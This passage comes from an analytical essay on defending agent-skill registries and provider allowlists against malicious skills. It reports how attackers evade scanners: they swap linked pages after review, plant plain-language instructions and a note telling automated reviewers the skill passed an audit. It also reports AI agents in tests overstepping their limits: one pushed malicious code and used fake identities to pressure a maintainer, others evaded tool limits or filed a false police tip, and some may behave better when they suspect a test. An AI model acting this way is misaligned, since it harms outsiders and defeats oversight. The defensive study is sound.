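In quieter periods, a detector like Sentry is more useful for choosing which skills people should review. Reviewers would examine about 23,500 skills instead of 100,000 and miss only three malicious ones. At ten minutes per skill, that would take about 3,900 hours, or roughly two reviewers working for a year. But only one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious, and it is hard to stay alert through so many false alarms. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed security warnings.

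An automated second check could reduce the number of flagged skills. In 2,887 cases where both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3-based detector had flagged a skill, Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare the skill with the documentation and code in the rest of its repository. For example, a command that looks alarming in a skill may be the normal way to install the project that the skill belongs to. Only 15 cases (0.5%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also looked at 18 of the flagged repositories and considered them all harmless.

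The check cost about a cent per skill, so running it on Sentry's 23,500 warnings would cost around $230. Nobody knows how many malicious skills it would wrongly clear, because the team had no set of known attacks to test it on. An attacker could also evade the check by surrounding a malicious skill with a convincing project. The method doesn't suit ClawHub, where skills are uploaded separately, without a repository to compare them with.

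Reviewing only what scanners flag may also miss malicious skills. In ClawHub's May data, none of the three scanners gave a warning for 50 of the 206 skills labelled malicious. Koc and colleagues attribute those 50 labels to the other information that ClawScan considers, such as a skill's origin.

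## Whether detection keeps pace with attackers who adapt

Benchmarks test detectors on existing attacks, but an attacker can study a detector and design a new skill to evade it. Detection also has a theoretical limit. Fred Cohen, one of the first computer scientists to study viruses, proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error.

### Cohen's contradiction

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly in altered form. Suppose somebody has a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and always correctly answers "virus" or "harmless". An attacker could then write a program, C, that runs D on C itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

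```
if D(C) = "virus":
    do nothing
else:
    infect another program
```

A program C can run any virus detector D on itself and act on the result. If D labels C a virus, C does nothing, so it is harmless. If D labels C harmless, C infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist. The same argument works for malicious skills, with "steal a password" in place of "infect another program".

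Useful detectors are still possible. Cohen proved that every detector gets at least one program wrong, but such mistakes may be rare among the programs people publish. The proof rules out only a detector with no misses and no false alarms, so a registry can choose which kind of mistake to accept. If D answers "virus" whenever there is doubt, its mistake about C is a false alarm over a program that does nothing. A detector that flags everything never misses a virus, though it is useless because it also flags every harmless program.

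Attackers can simply run a scanner on their own computers and revise a skill until it passes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three ClawHub scanners whose source code is public. Keeping a scanner's code private may not help much. The security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the skills.sh scanners run only as remote services.

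Cohen also assumes that the detector can examine the whole program. If a skill sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, the skill file does not contain the whole program, so even a flawless scanner of skill files could miss the attack.

### ClawHub under scanning

The first campaign on ClawHub relied on volume more than disguise. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February 2026 the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. Removing skills one at a time barely slowed the attackers. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill named "clawhub" that had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk researcher found it on 2 February. The marketplace removed it on 3 February, and Snyk found an active variant later that day. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues,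 2026) listed 76 confirmed malicious skills on 5 February, eight of which people could still install at the time.

ClawHub then began sending every skill to VirusTotal, and within days attackers moved the harmful content out of the scanned files. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts. Where earlier skills had often contained an encoded command that a scanner could recognise, these contained only ordinary documentation and an instruction to install a tool from a convincing website. The "google" skill had already kept part of its attack on an outside page, but the new skills left almost nothing in the files to detect.

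Outside researchers found these skills too. Moving the malware to a website left all 40 skills dependent on one site. Vercel, which hosted it, had taken it offline by 9 February, and that disarmed every skill at once. OpenSourceMalware also complained that skills removed from ClawHub stayed in ClawHub's public GitHub archive, which many people copied. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub later withdrew the registry's public Git history. That may have closed off one way for old malware to spread, but it also removed a record that outside researchers had been using.

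By April, ClawHub had four layers of screening. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) lists them as a search for dangerous code patterns, a search for signs of prompt injection, an assessment by a language model, and VirusTotal. Tencent, whose own scanner ClawHub also uses, thought these layers could stop crude attacks like the first campaign but that the threat persisted. *MalSkills* (2026) supports the view that the threat persisted, reporting 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across ClawHub, skills.sh and a third registry. All three registries already claimed to screen their listings, though some of the malicious skills may predate the screening.

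Unit 42 looked at ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two offered help with the trading site TradingView and used the familiar fake prerequisite to install a password stealer on Macs. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. The malware and the server behind it were new, but the skills' text followed the pattern of more than 300 skills from the first campaign.

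Another skill, omnicogg, used a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog publicly disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. This was mainly a failure to act on a report, because removing a skill that JFrog had already identified did not require better detection.

The other two skills are harder for a scanner to judge, because neither installed malware. One, money-radar, gave advice about banks and brokers and always recommended products through its publisher's referral links, from a list the publisher could change at any time. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token before they did. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells protection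 against such skills, and five examples aren't enough to tell how often the screening failed.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a larger study, gives a better idea of how much ClawHub cleaned up. It took a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills on 20 April. Its system picked out 2,473 candidates, and manual review confirmed 627 as malicious, most of them from a few publishers. When the team checked again on 15 July, it could identify only 23 of the 627 in the registry, so about 96% had gone. ClawHub had labelled 19 of the remaining skills malicious and four suspicious. The two snapshots can't show whether a typical malicious skill lasted two days or two months, or whose report led to its removal.

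### From more scanners to plain-language attacks

On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, mainly added warnings. In the 84,560 reports that Yang and colleagues collected, 45.8% of skills carried a recommendation against installation.

Using several scanners didn't resolve doubtful cases either. Xiong and Zhang compared the verdicts of a language model, fixed rules and VirusTotal on 61,990 skills in June and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). They had two experts label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After weighting, the scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the experts thought a person should review. "Should review" is much broader than "malicious", and the sample came from a small group of skills that hadn't changed since March, so these figures don't measure how much malware got through.

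In October, VirusTotal reported that 6,637 of the 35,878 skills people had submitted to it, or 18.5%, were malicious (*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, 2026). That share is a poor estimate of how common malicious skills are in registries, since people often submit files they already suspect. More usefully, the report found that 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code and relied entirely on plain-language instructions for the attack.

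In only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%) had the author hidden those instructions so that a person viewing the file normally wouldn't notice them. One of the 90 also included a note, addressed to automated reviewers, that an audit had found the skill safe. VirusTotal says that in most of the skills without hidden text, someone who read the files could see the harmful part, though it might look routine.

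It seems likely that attackers rarely hide their instructions because they rarely need to. Few people read a skill before installing it, and older scanners can't interpret the text. If so, attackers could easily hide their instructions better once more scanners read for meaning. But VirusTotal counts only the attacks its own analysis recognises, so its total may leave out the best-hidden ones. VirusTotal also does not report how long the skills had been available.

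### Harmless when scanned

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show attacks that did not exist when a scanner first examined the skill. The first was a test by the security company AIR, whose skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News describes what AIR did:

1. AIR submitted the skill to a repository of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days.
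2. The skill told agents to follow the installation guide at a web address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first, that address led to the genuine guide.
3. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those on skills.sh, marked the skill safe.
4. AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the guide with one that told agents to download and run a script.

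The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. A criminal's script could have taken anything the agent had access to.

AIR said the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own marketplace of managed skills when it published the result. But others can check the method. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the programmer Johannes Hoppe (2026) traced the submission and the skill file on GitHub and found the file still online on 23 September, three months after AIR described the test. AIR said the test took less than an hour to prepare.

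The second case was a real attack, on skills.sh. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how someone cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document that had agents download a program for stealing passwords and keys. That day, the leading copy ranked eighth on the site's trending list. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August while testing a large batch for a conference talk, and skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report. The malicious versions had been available for about three weeks.

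The attacker also put the same kind of password stealer into two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Outside researchers and an Amazon scanning service spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. PyPI has had years to build a network of people and tools that inspect new packages, while skills.sh is new. The packages also contained the malware itself, which made them easier to recognise than a setup document. Even so, downloads of both packages were recorded until 26 July, so quick detection did not immediately end the malware's distribution.

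By early August, the installation counters for the cloned Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put "1.7 million downloads" in its headline, but the number of victims is unknown and probably far smaller:

- The total adds up the counters of about six skills, several of which stood near 300,000. If everyone installed the whole family, 1.7 million would mean about 300,000 installations.
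- One person can install a skill many times, and attackers can inflate the counters.
- Some people installed the skills before 11 July, when they were harmless.
- The dangerous instructions were in a document that an agent opened only when it needed to set up Paperclip.

Zenity, which sells security for agents, announced the findings together with its own free scanning service (Zenity, 2026). Removing the skills from skills.sh did not remove them from users' machines.

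The two cases call for different defences. The Paperclip attacker changed files in the skill's own repository, so a registry could catch this kind of attack by scanning every update before users receive it. AIR changed a page outside the repository, so rescanning the skill would have found the same harmless text unless the scanner also followed the link and received the same content as the agents.

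Many legitimate skills depend on outside content, so a registry that refused all such skills would block them too. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched material from third parties, such as web pages or social media posts. A narrower ban on loading code or instructions from outside would have affected only 2.9% of skills, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. One skill it would have covered, for the agent social network Moltbook, checks for new instructions every few hours. Whoever runs Moltbook could therefore redirect the agents of its 1.5 million users without changing anything in a registry. The narrower ban might still have missed AIR's skill, because its link looked like a reference to documentation.

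### How much there is to check

Snyk counted fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 by early February. ClawHub kept growing through the spring, from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, according to Xiong and Zhang, a net gain of about 350 a day. But new listings peaked in March, and in the three weeks to 14 July the registry gained only about 130 a day. A team that could handle ClawHub's submissions in March should have had fewer to handle in the summer.

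Yang and colleagues report that SkillsMP had indexed more than four million skill files by November, up from 1.6 million in June, and that it still had no scanner. An attacker whose skill ClawHub rejects can put it in a public code repository and wait for a crawler to list it. Better detection at one registry may therefore move some attacks elsewhere instead of preventing them.

Scanners need to check updates as well as new skills. The security company ESET reported in the spring that thousands of skills were arriving each day and that 28% of those it had scanned were new versions of existing skills. A scanner that checks only new names would have missed the Paperclip attack, because the names were already six days old when the skills became dangerous.

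### What a variant costs and what a check costs

Li and colleagues point out that in ClawHub's early months, publishing another copy of a malicious skill required only the time to prepare the files. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 real attacks in MalSkillBench, only 193 were left. Attackers had mostly republished the same files under different names.

A registry such as ClawHub could easily reject exact copies of known malware from any account, before scanning them, if it also kept a hash that covered the skill's files but not the publisher's details. Attackers could get around this by changing one character.

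Automated checks are also cheap enough that registries can rescan every skill whenever their detector improves. Etteib and colleagues reported that full reading cost about a twentieth of a cent per skill. At that price, rereading all 68,096 skills that ClawHub had in July would cost about $38.

Most of the work in detection is reviewing the skills that a scanner flags. Suppose a registry receives 500 skills a day and a person spends ten minutes on each flagged skill. If the scanner flags 45.8% of them, as SkillSpector did on ClawHub, reviewing the 229 flagged skills would take 38 hours a day, or about five reviewers. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests, skill-vetter, wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless skills. At that rate, there would be about 32 false alarms a day, which would take just over five hours to review.

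That detector missed 7% of malicious skills. If an attacker writes ten variants and each has an independent 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The calculation is unrealistic for clones, since a detector that catches one will probably catch the rest. It applies better to an attacker who writes ten substantially different skills, which takes longer. An attacker who can run the detector privately doesn't have to rely on chance, because they can test variants first and publish the one that passes.

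Rejecting one skill therefore does little to set an attacker back. The malware behind it still works, and criminals can rent a common Mac password stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. Registries can do more damage by targeting things that take time to replace. When a registry bans an account, the attacker also loses the account's age and reputation, and taking down a shared website disables every skill that relies on it. The Paperclip attacker spent nine days preparing the clone and building up installations before using it, and early detection would have wasted that work.

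### Whom better AI models help

Attackers can use language models to produce variants that share no text or code. In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) predict that AI agents carrying out network intrusions will vary their methods so much that signatures become harder to write and useful for less time. Malicious skills are easier to vary than intrusions, because most of the attack can be ordinary prose. Guo and colleagues used only a modified 35-billion-parameter model to produce more than 3,000 malicious skills for MalSkillBench, so attackers don't depend on the leading companies' models.

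Mittelsteadt and colleagues also recommend that defenders use AI to pick out the alerts that matter. For scanning skills, the choice of model can greatly affect accuracy. When Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, on one set of real malicious skills, its F1 score was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. Some scanners detected a threat but rated it too low to block, or dismissed it in a later review. Rewriting skill-vetter's instructions to address such mistakes raised its average score in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points. Defenders can make improvements like these in an afternoon and apply them to every skill in a registry.

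Attackers can defeat a signature by rewording an attack, but a request for someone's passwords means the same thing in any wording. Better models should therefore help defenders more than attackers when the whole attack is in the files. They help much less when the harmful part appears later on another website, or when the harm depends on motive, as with money-radar's referral links. Attackers have good reason to move towards these two kinds of attack.

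A better model inside the agent could still help with attacks that appear later, because the agent reads the outside page at the time of use. Trend Micro saw Claude Opus 4.5 recognise a fake prerequisite that the older GPT-4o accepted. AIR's skill would be harder for the agent to recognise as malicious, because every instruction in it was reasonable and only the web address was wrong.

### How to tell who is winning

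The number of malicious skills that researchers find is a poor guide to whether detection is keeping pace with attackers. Paubox reports that between March and May the number of skills ESET had scanned grew from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, and the number it considered malicious grew from about 600 to more than 3,000. The share it considered malicious therefore fell from 1% to about 0.3%. Attackers may have become more active, ESET may have added safer registries, or its scanner may have missed more malicious skills.

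| Measurement | Sign that detection is gaining | Sign that it is losing |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a skill turning harmful to its removal | Weeks shrink to hours | Skills stay up as long or longer |
| Machines that run the skill before removal | Fewer per attack | More per attack |
| Who finds it first | The registry's own checks | Outside researchers or victims |
| Recall on attacks newer than the detector | Close to recall on old attacks | Far below it |
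| Malicious share of a random sample of approved skills | Falls | Rises |
| False alarms at the same recall | Fewer | More |

The first measurement has to start when a skill turns harmful, not when it first appears. Otherwise it would include the six days when the Paperclip skills were harmless. Registries have the upload and removal records needed for this and could publish the results every month. They know less about how many machines were affected, because download counts don't show whether anyone ran the skill.

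Researchers can measure a detector's recall on new attacks by freezing it and testing it only on malicious skills that appeared afterwards. If recall drops sharply within a few weeks, the detector's makers have to keep updating it just to maintain its recall.

Random sampling is the only entry in the table that can reveal attacks nobody has noticed, but it takes a lot of work. If 0.16% of approved skills are malicious, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 16. At ten minutes per skill, one person would need most of a year to review it. If the next sample contained 10, it would still be difficult to tell whether the drop was a real improvement or chance. With less work, a registry could supplement these samples by commissioning harmless test attacks like AIR's, without warning its reviewers, and recording how many get through and how long each one lasts.

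## Whether vetted providers stay safe

The operators of an allowlist have to judge correctly which providers to admit, but they don't have to recognise every new attack. An allowlist can fail in four ways: reviewers may miss something harmful, the list may attract dishonest applicants, attackers may take over an honest provider, or an honest provider's own agent may misbehave. Agent directories are too new to provide much evidence on the first two, but websites and Windows programs have gone through similar vetting for decades.

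### Trust seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. A seal tells visitors something useful only if good sites are more likely to have one than bad sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

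Lax review can reverse this, because bad sites want to look good and can easily get the seal. Economists call this adverse selection.

Edelman judged the sites independently using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine.

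| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

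Complicated sites have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and might also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association was weaker but still statistically significant. A harder objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict adware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could follow all of them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practices. Users of agent directories could make the same mistake, for example by assuming that Anthropic's "Verified" label means a connector is secure.

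TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before being certified. This shows that TRUSTe did some review, but not that it turned away the right applicants. It relied heavily on sites' own reports and charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman cites only two revocations in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 led TRUSTe to require any change from a member.

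The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy also rose as the list grew, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman applied recent ratings to the old member lists, so these figures show what kind of site joined, not how the sites behaved in earlier years.

BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. These requirements probably helped keep untrustworthy sites out, but only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, so its better result could be chance. Its stricter review also kept the list short. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

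TRUSTe's later record suggests that Edelman was right to worry. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

An agent directory with quick automatic checks and a valuable label could attract bad applicants in the same way. Its operator could check for this by repeating Edelman's comparison, applying the same independent test to listed and unlisted components.

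### Malware with a valid signature

Windows programs are a more direct comparison because companies called certificate authorities vet the publisher. They check the publisher's identity and issue a certificate, which the publisher uses to sign programs. Windows then shows users a verified name.

For *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras looked for malware that had passed this check. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on users' computers. After removing adware and similar nuisances, they kept signed files that at least 20 antivirus products detected. That left 325 samples of obvious malware. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures, many of them copied from other programs. The other 189 were properly signed, using 111 certificates.

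| How the attackers got a valid signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Probably stole a legitimate publisher's key | 72 |
| Infected a legitimate developer's machine | 3 |
| Posed as a real company when applying | 22 |
| Applied through a shell company | 5 |
| Unclear | 9 |

The authorities' review failed in 27 cases. Better checks on applicants would not have prevented another 75, about two-thirds of the total, because the authority had apparently approved an honest publisher that later lost control of its key or computer.

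The split is uncertain because the team treated a certificate as stolen if it had signed both harmless and malicious programs. An attacker could create the same pattern by signing a few harmless programs. The team emailed 23 of the apparent victims and got eight replies. All eight said the certificates were theirs, and five had not known about the abuse.

Signed programs still seem to have been safer on average, which was not true of sites with TRUSTe's seal. Only about 1.5% of the files that Symantec flagged had a signature, compared with roughly 6.6% of the programs in its wider download records. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of records.

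A trusted name can also weaken other defences. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from other files onto five known ransomware samples. The signatures didn't match the files, so any proper check would have rejected them, but 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one altered copy. The team thinks the products scanned signed files less carefully to save time. A company that stops scanning components because they are on its allowlist would take a similar risk.

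In February 2017, Microsoft began requiring certificate authorities to follow stricter rules, including better identity checks and secure hardware for storing keys, but the abuse continued. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found 11,797 certificates from public authorities that attackers had used to sign malware. This total isn't comparable with the 111 from 2017, because Zhao and colleagues had much more data and required only three antivirus products to flag a file. Attackers signed four times as many malicious samples with such certificates in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years.

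Attackers may also now rely more on deceiving certificate authorities. Zhao and colleagues could classify only 536 of the certificates. Of those, 298 (56%) went to people using stolen or invented identities, and the other 238 involved stolen keys. Attackers can also buy certificates instead of applying for them. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) examines four leading vendors in an underground certificate market.

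Abuse varied widely among certificate authorities. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign accounted for a far larger share of the abused certificates than of ordinary signed software, while Microsoft had a low rate of abuse. Whether a listing is good evidence that a provider is safe therefore depends on how well the provider was vetted.

### When attackers take over an honest provider

Drift was an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Drift held an access token for each connected account, which let it access the account without a password. It was available in Salesforce's app marketplace, where Salesforce reviews the security of listed apps.

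In August 2025, attackers used stolen Salesloft Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts for at least ten days, according to Google's threat-intelligence team, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google estimated that this one provider had exposed more than 700 organisations. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so even expert customers had missed the danger. Salesloft's investigators traced the attack to the company's GitHub account, which the intruders had access to between March and June.

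Reviewing Drift again would probably not have helped, because it was still working as intended and the attackers used its access. Limits on that access helped at least one customer. Okta, which sells login services, reported that someone tried to use its stolen token but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

Attackers can reach even more people by infecting the computers where developers build software. Kim and colleagues studied Induc, malware that added itself to programs as developers compiled them. The developers then unknowingly signed and distributed the infected programs. In Symantec's data, 180 infected developer machines led to 93,016 infected machines in total, or about 517 per developer machine.

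A similar case affected agent software in March 2026. Attackers stole the publishing credentials for LiteLLM, a popular library that lets programs use many language models, and published two malicious versions. PyPI blocked them within hours.

Sometimes the provider itself turns malicious. The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Koi reported in September 2025 that the package's first 15 versions worked as advertised, but the next one contained an extra line that secretly sent the author a copy of every email. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, but the estimate relied on a guess that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

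The package was on npm, an open registry for JavaScript software, so no allowlist failed in that case. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, so a check of the author's identity might have kept it off a vetted list. But a reviewer who looked only at the code in earlier versions would have found nothing wrong.

Allowlists can make such takeovers more damaging by steering many users towards the same few providers. They also leave a company exposed to every provider it admits. Suppose a company allows 30 providers and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious compromise in a given year. The chance of at least one is

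1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The 2% is invented, but it shows that a list of individually reliable providers can still fail quite often.

### When a reputable provider's agent misbehaves

In each of those cases, a person meant to do harm, but an agent can also harm outsiders when its provider is honest and nobody has hijacked it. The clearest examples come from tests of leading AI models in 2026.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what new models can do, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

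In the most serious attempt, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might follow them. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases alert humans had prevented it, rather than a technical barrier.

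AISI ran the agents under unusual conditions, with internet access and with safeguards that normally block misuse turned off. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope, but the agent misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, so the incident can't show how often it would happen with ordinary customers.

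AISI's follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), examined why the model had acted this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation for the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5. Excluding one company from an allowlist would therefore not remove the risk.

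Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, passing a directory's review is much weaker evidence of what it will do later.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or payment, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

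Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police web form to submit a made-up tip about someone seen near an unsolved killing. The model's job was to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions were in effect a denylist that did not cover submitting forms.

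Discovery times varied widely. AISI's incident began on 25 July, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the alert came from monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the agents. The police tip was dated 18 July, and the police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found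 it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

Few providers have the staff or the records for a search like that, so smaller ones could easily take longer to notice such behaviour. A list that vets companies by reputation would probably have admitted both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its operators could reasonably expect the two companies to investigate quickly and report honestly afterwards.

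### How much revocation and pinning help

Even if listed providers sometimes fail, supporters of allowlists can argue that a list makes failures easier to deal with, because the list's operator can remove a provider for everyone at once and knows whom to hold responsible.

The Drift case partly supports this. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace, so customers did not each have to discover the attack and disconnect Drift themselves. But the attackers had already copied the data, and customers still had to replace any passwords and keys it contained.

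Revocation has worked much less well for signed programs. By 2017, authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates that Kim and colleagues studied. They had revoked four of the five that went to shell companies but only 11 of the 72 that attackers had probably stolen. One likely reason is that revoking an honest company's certificate can invalidate its legitimate programs. After the Stuxnet attack, for example, revoking a stolen certificate invalidated every harmless program signed with it after the malware. An authority can spare those programs by setting a later cutoff date, but some malware may then stay valid too.

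Revocations can also fail to reach users. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues found that some computers still trusted certificates after authorities had revoked them. In newer data from Zhao and colleagues, authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the certificates used to sign malware, and 40% of the malware samples signed with public authorities' certificates still passed Windows' official check. Some attackers held several certificates under slightly different names, so losing one did not stop them.

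A directory that controls the connection to a remote service can cut it off quickly, as Salesforce did. An agent skill is more like a signed program, because installed copies keep working unless the agent checks for revocations.

List operators often disclaim responsibility for the providers they approve. TRUSTe's terms, for example, told users not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, or at least publishing the complaints they receive. Either would give an agent directory a stronger reason to remove bad providers. Liability would also make the directory more cautious about admitting unknown ones.

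Pinning is the best defence against a bad update. A company that had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the line that copied its emails, and one that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would have avoided the two malicious releases. Pinning does not help if the approved version is already infected, as could happen with malware like Induc.

Customers cannot pin the version of a remote service. Drift ran on Salesloft's systems, so customers had no file to freeze, and even unchanged code would not have protected the stolen tokens. For remote services, the useful controls are narrow permissions, short-lived tokens and restrictions on where a token works, like Okta's.

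Pinning an AI model has a further limit, because the same model can behave differently each time it runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs and stayed within bounds in the other 34. A reviewer would probably notice something that common, but rarer behaviour is easy to miss. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a reviewer who tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

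0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Customers who then ran the approved agent a million times could expect about 1,000 harmful runs, even if nobody had changed a single file.

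## Who decides which agents may use a website

A website operator has to decide almost immediately whether to answer a visiting agent's requests, without being able to test the agent first. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites, offers operators a directory of agents it has vetted. Amazon went to court to keep one company's shopping assistant out of its store. Both measures raise the question of how much say a website should have over the software its visitors use.

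### How an agent signs its requests

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by their internet address or their user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot gives its name. Addresses change, and anyone can copy a line of text. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to each request. In late August of that year, Cloudflare built a programme called signed agents on top of it, as described by Lee, in *The age of agents*. It works as follows:

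1. The agent service creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a set address on its own domain.
2. The service fills in a form to apply for a place in Cloudflare's directory. Cloudflare checks the application against its policy for signed agents.
3. When a user gives the agent a task, such as booking a flight, the agent opens websites in a browser that usually runs on the service's computers. The service signs each request with its private key.
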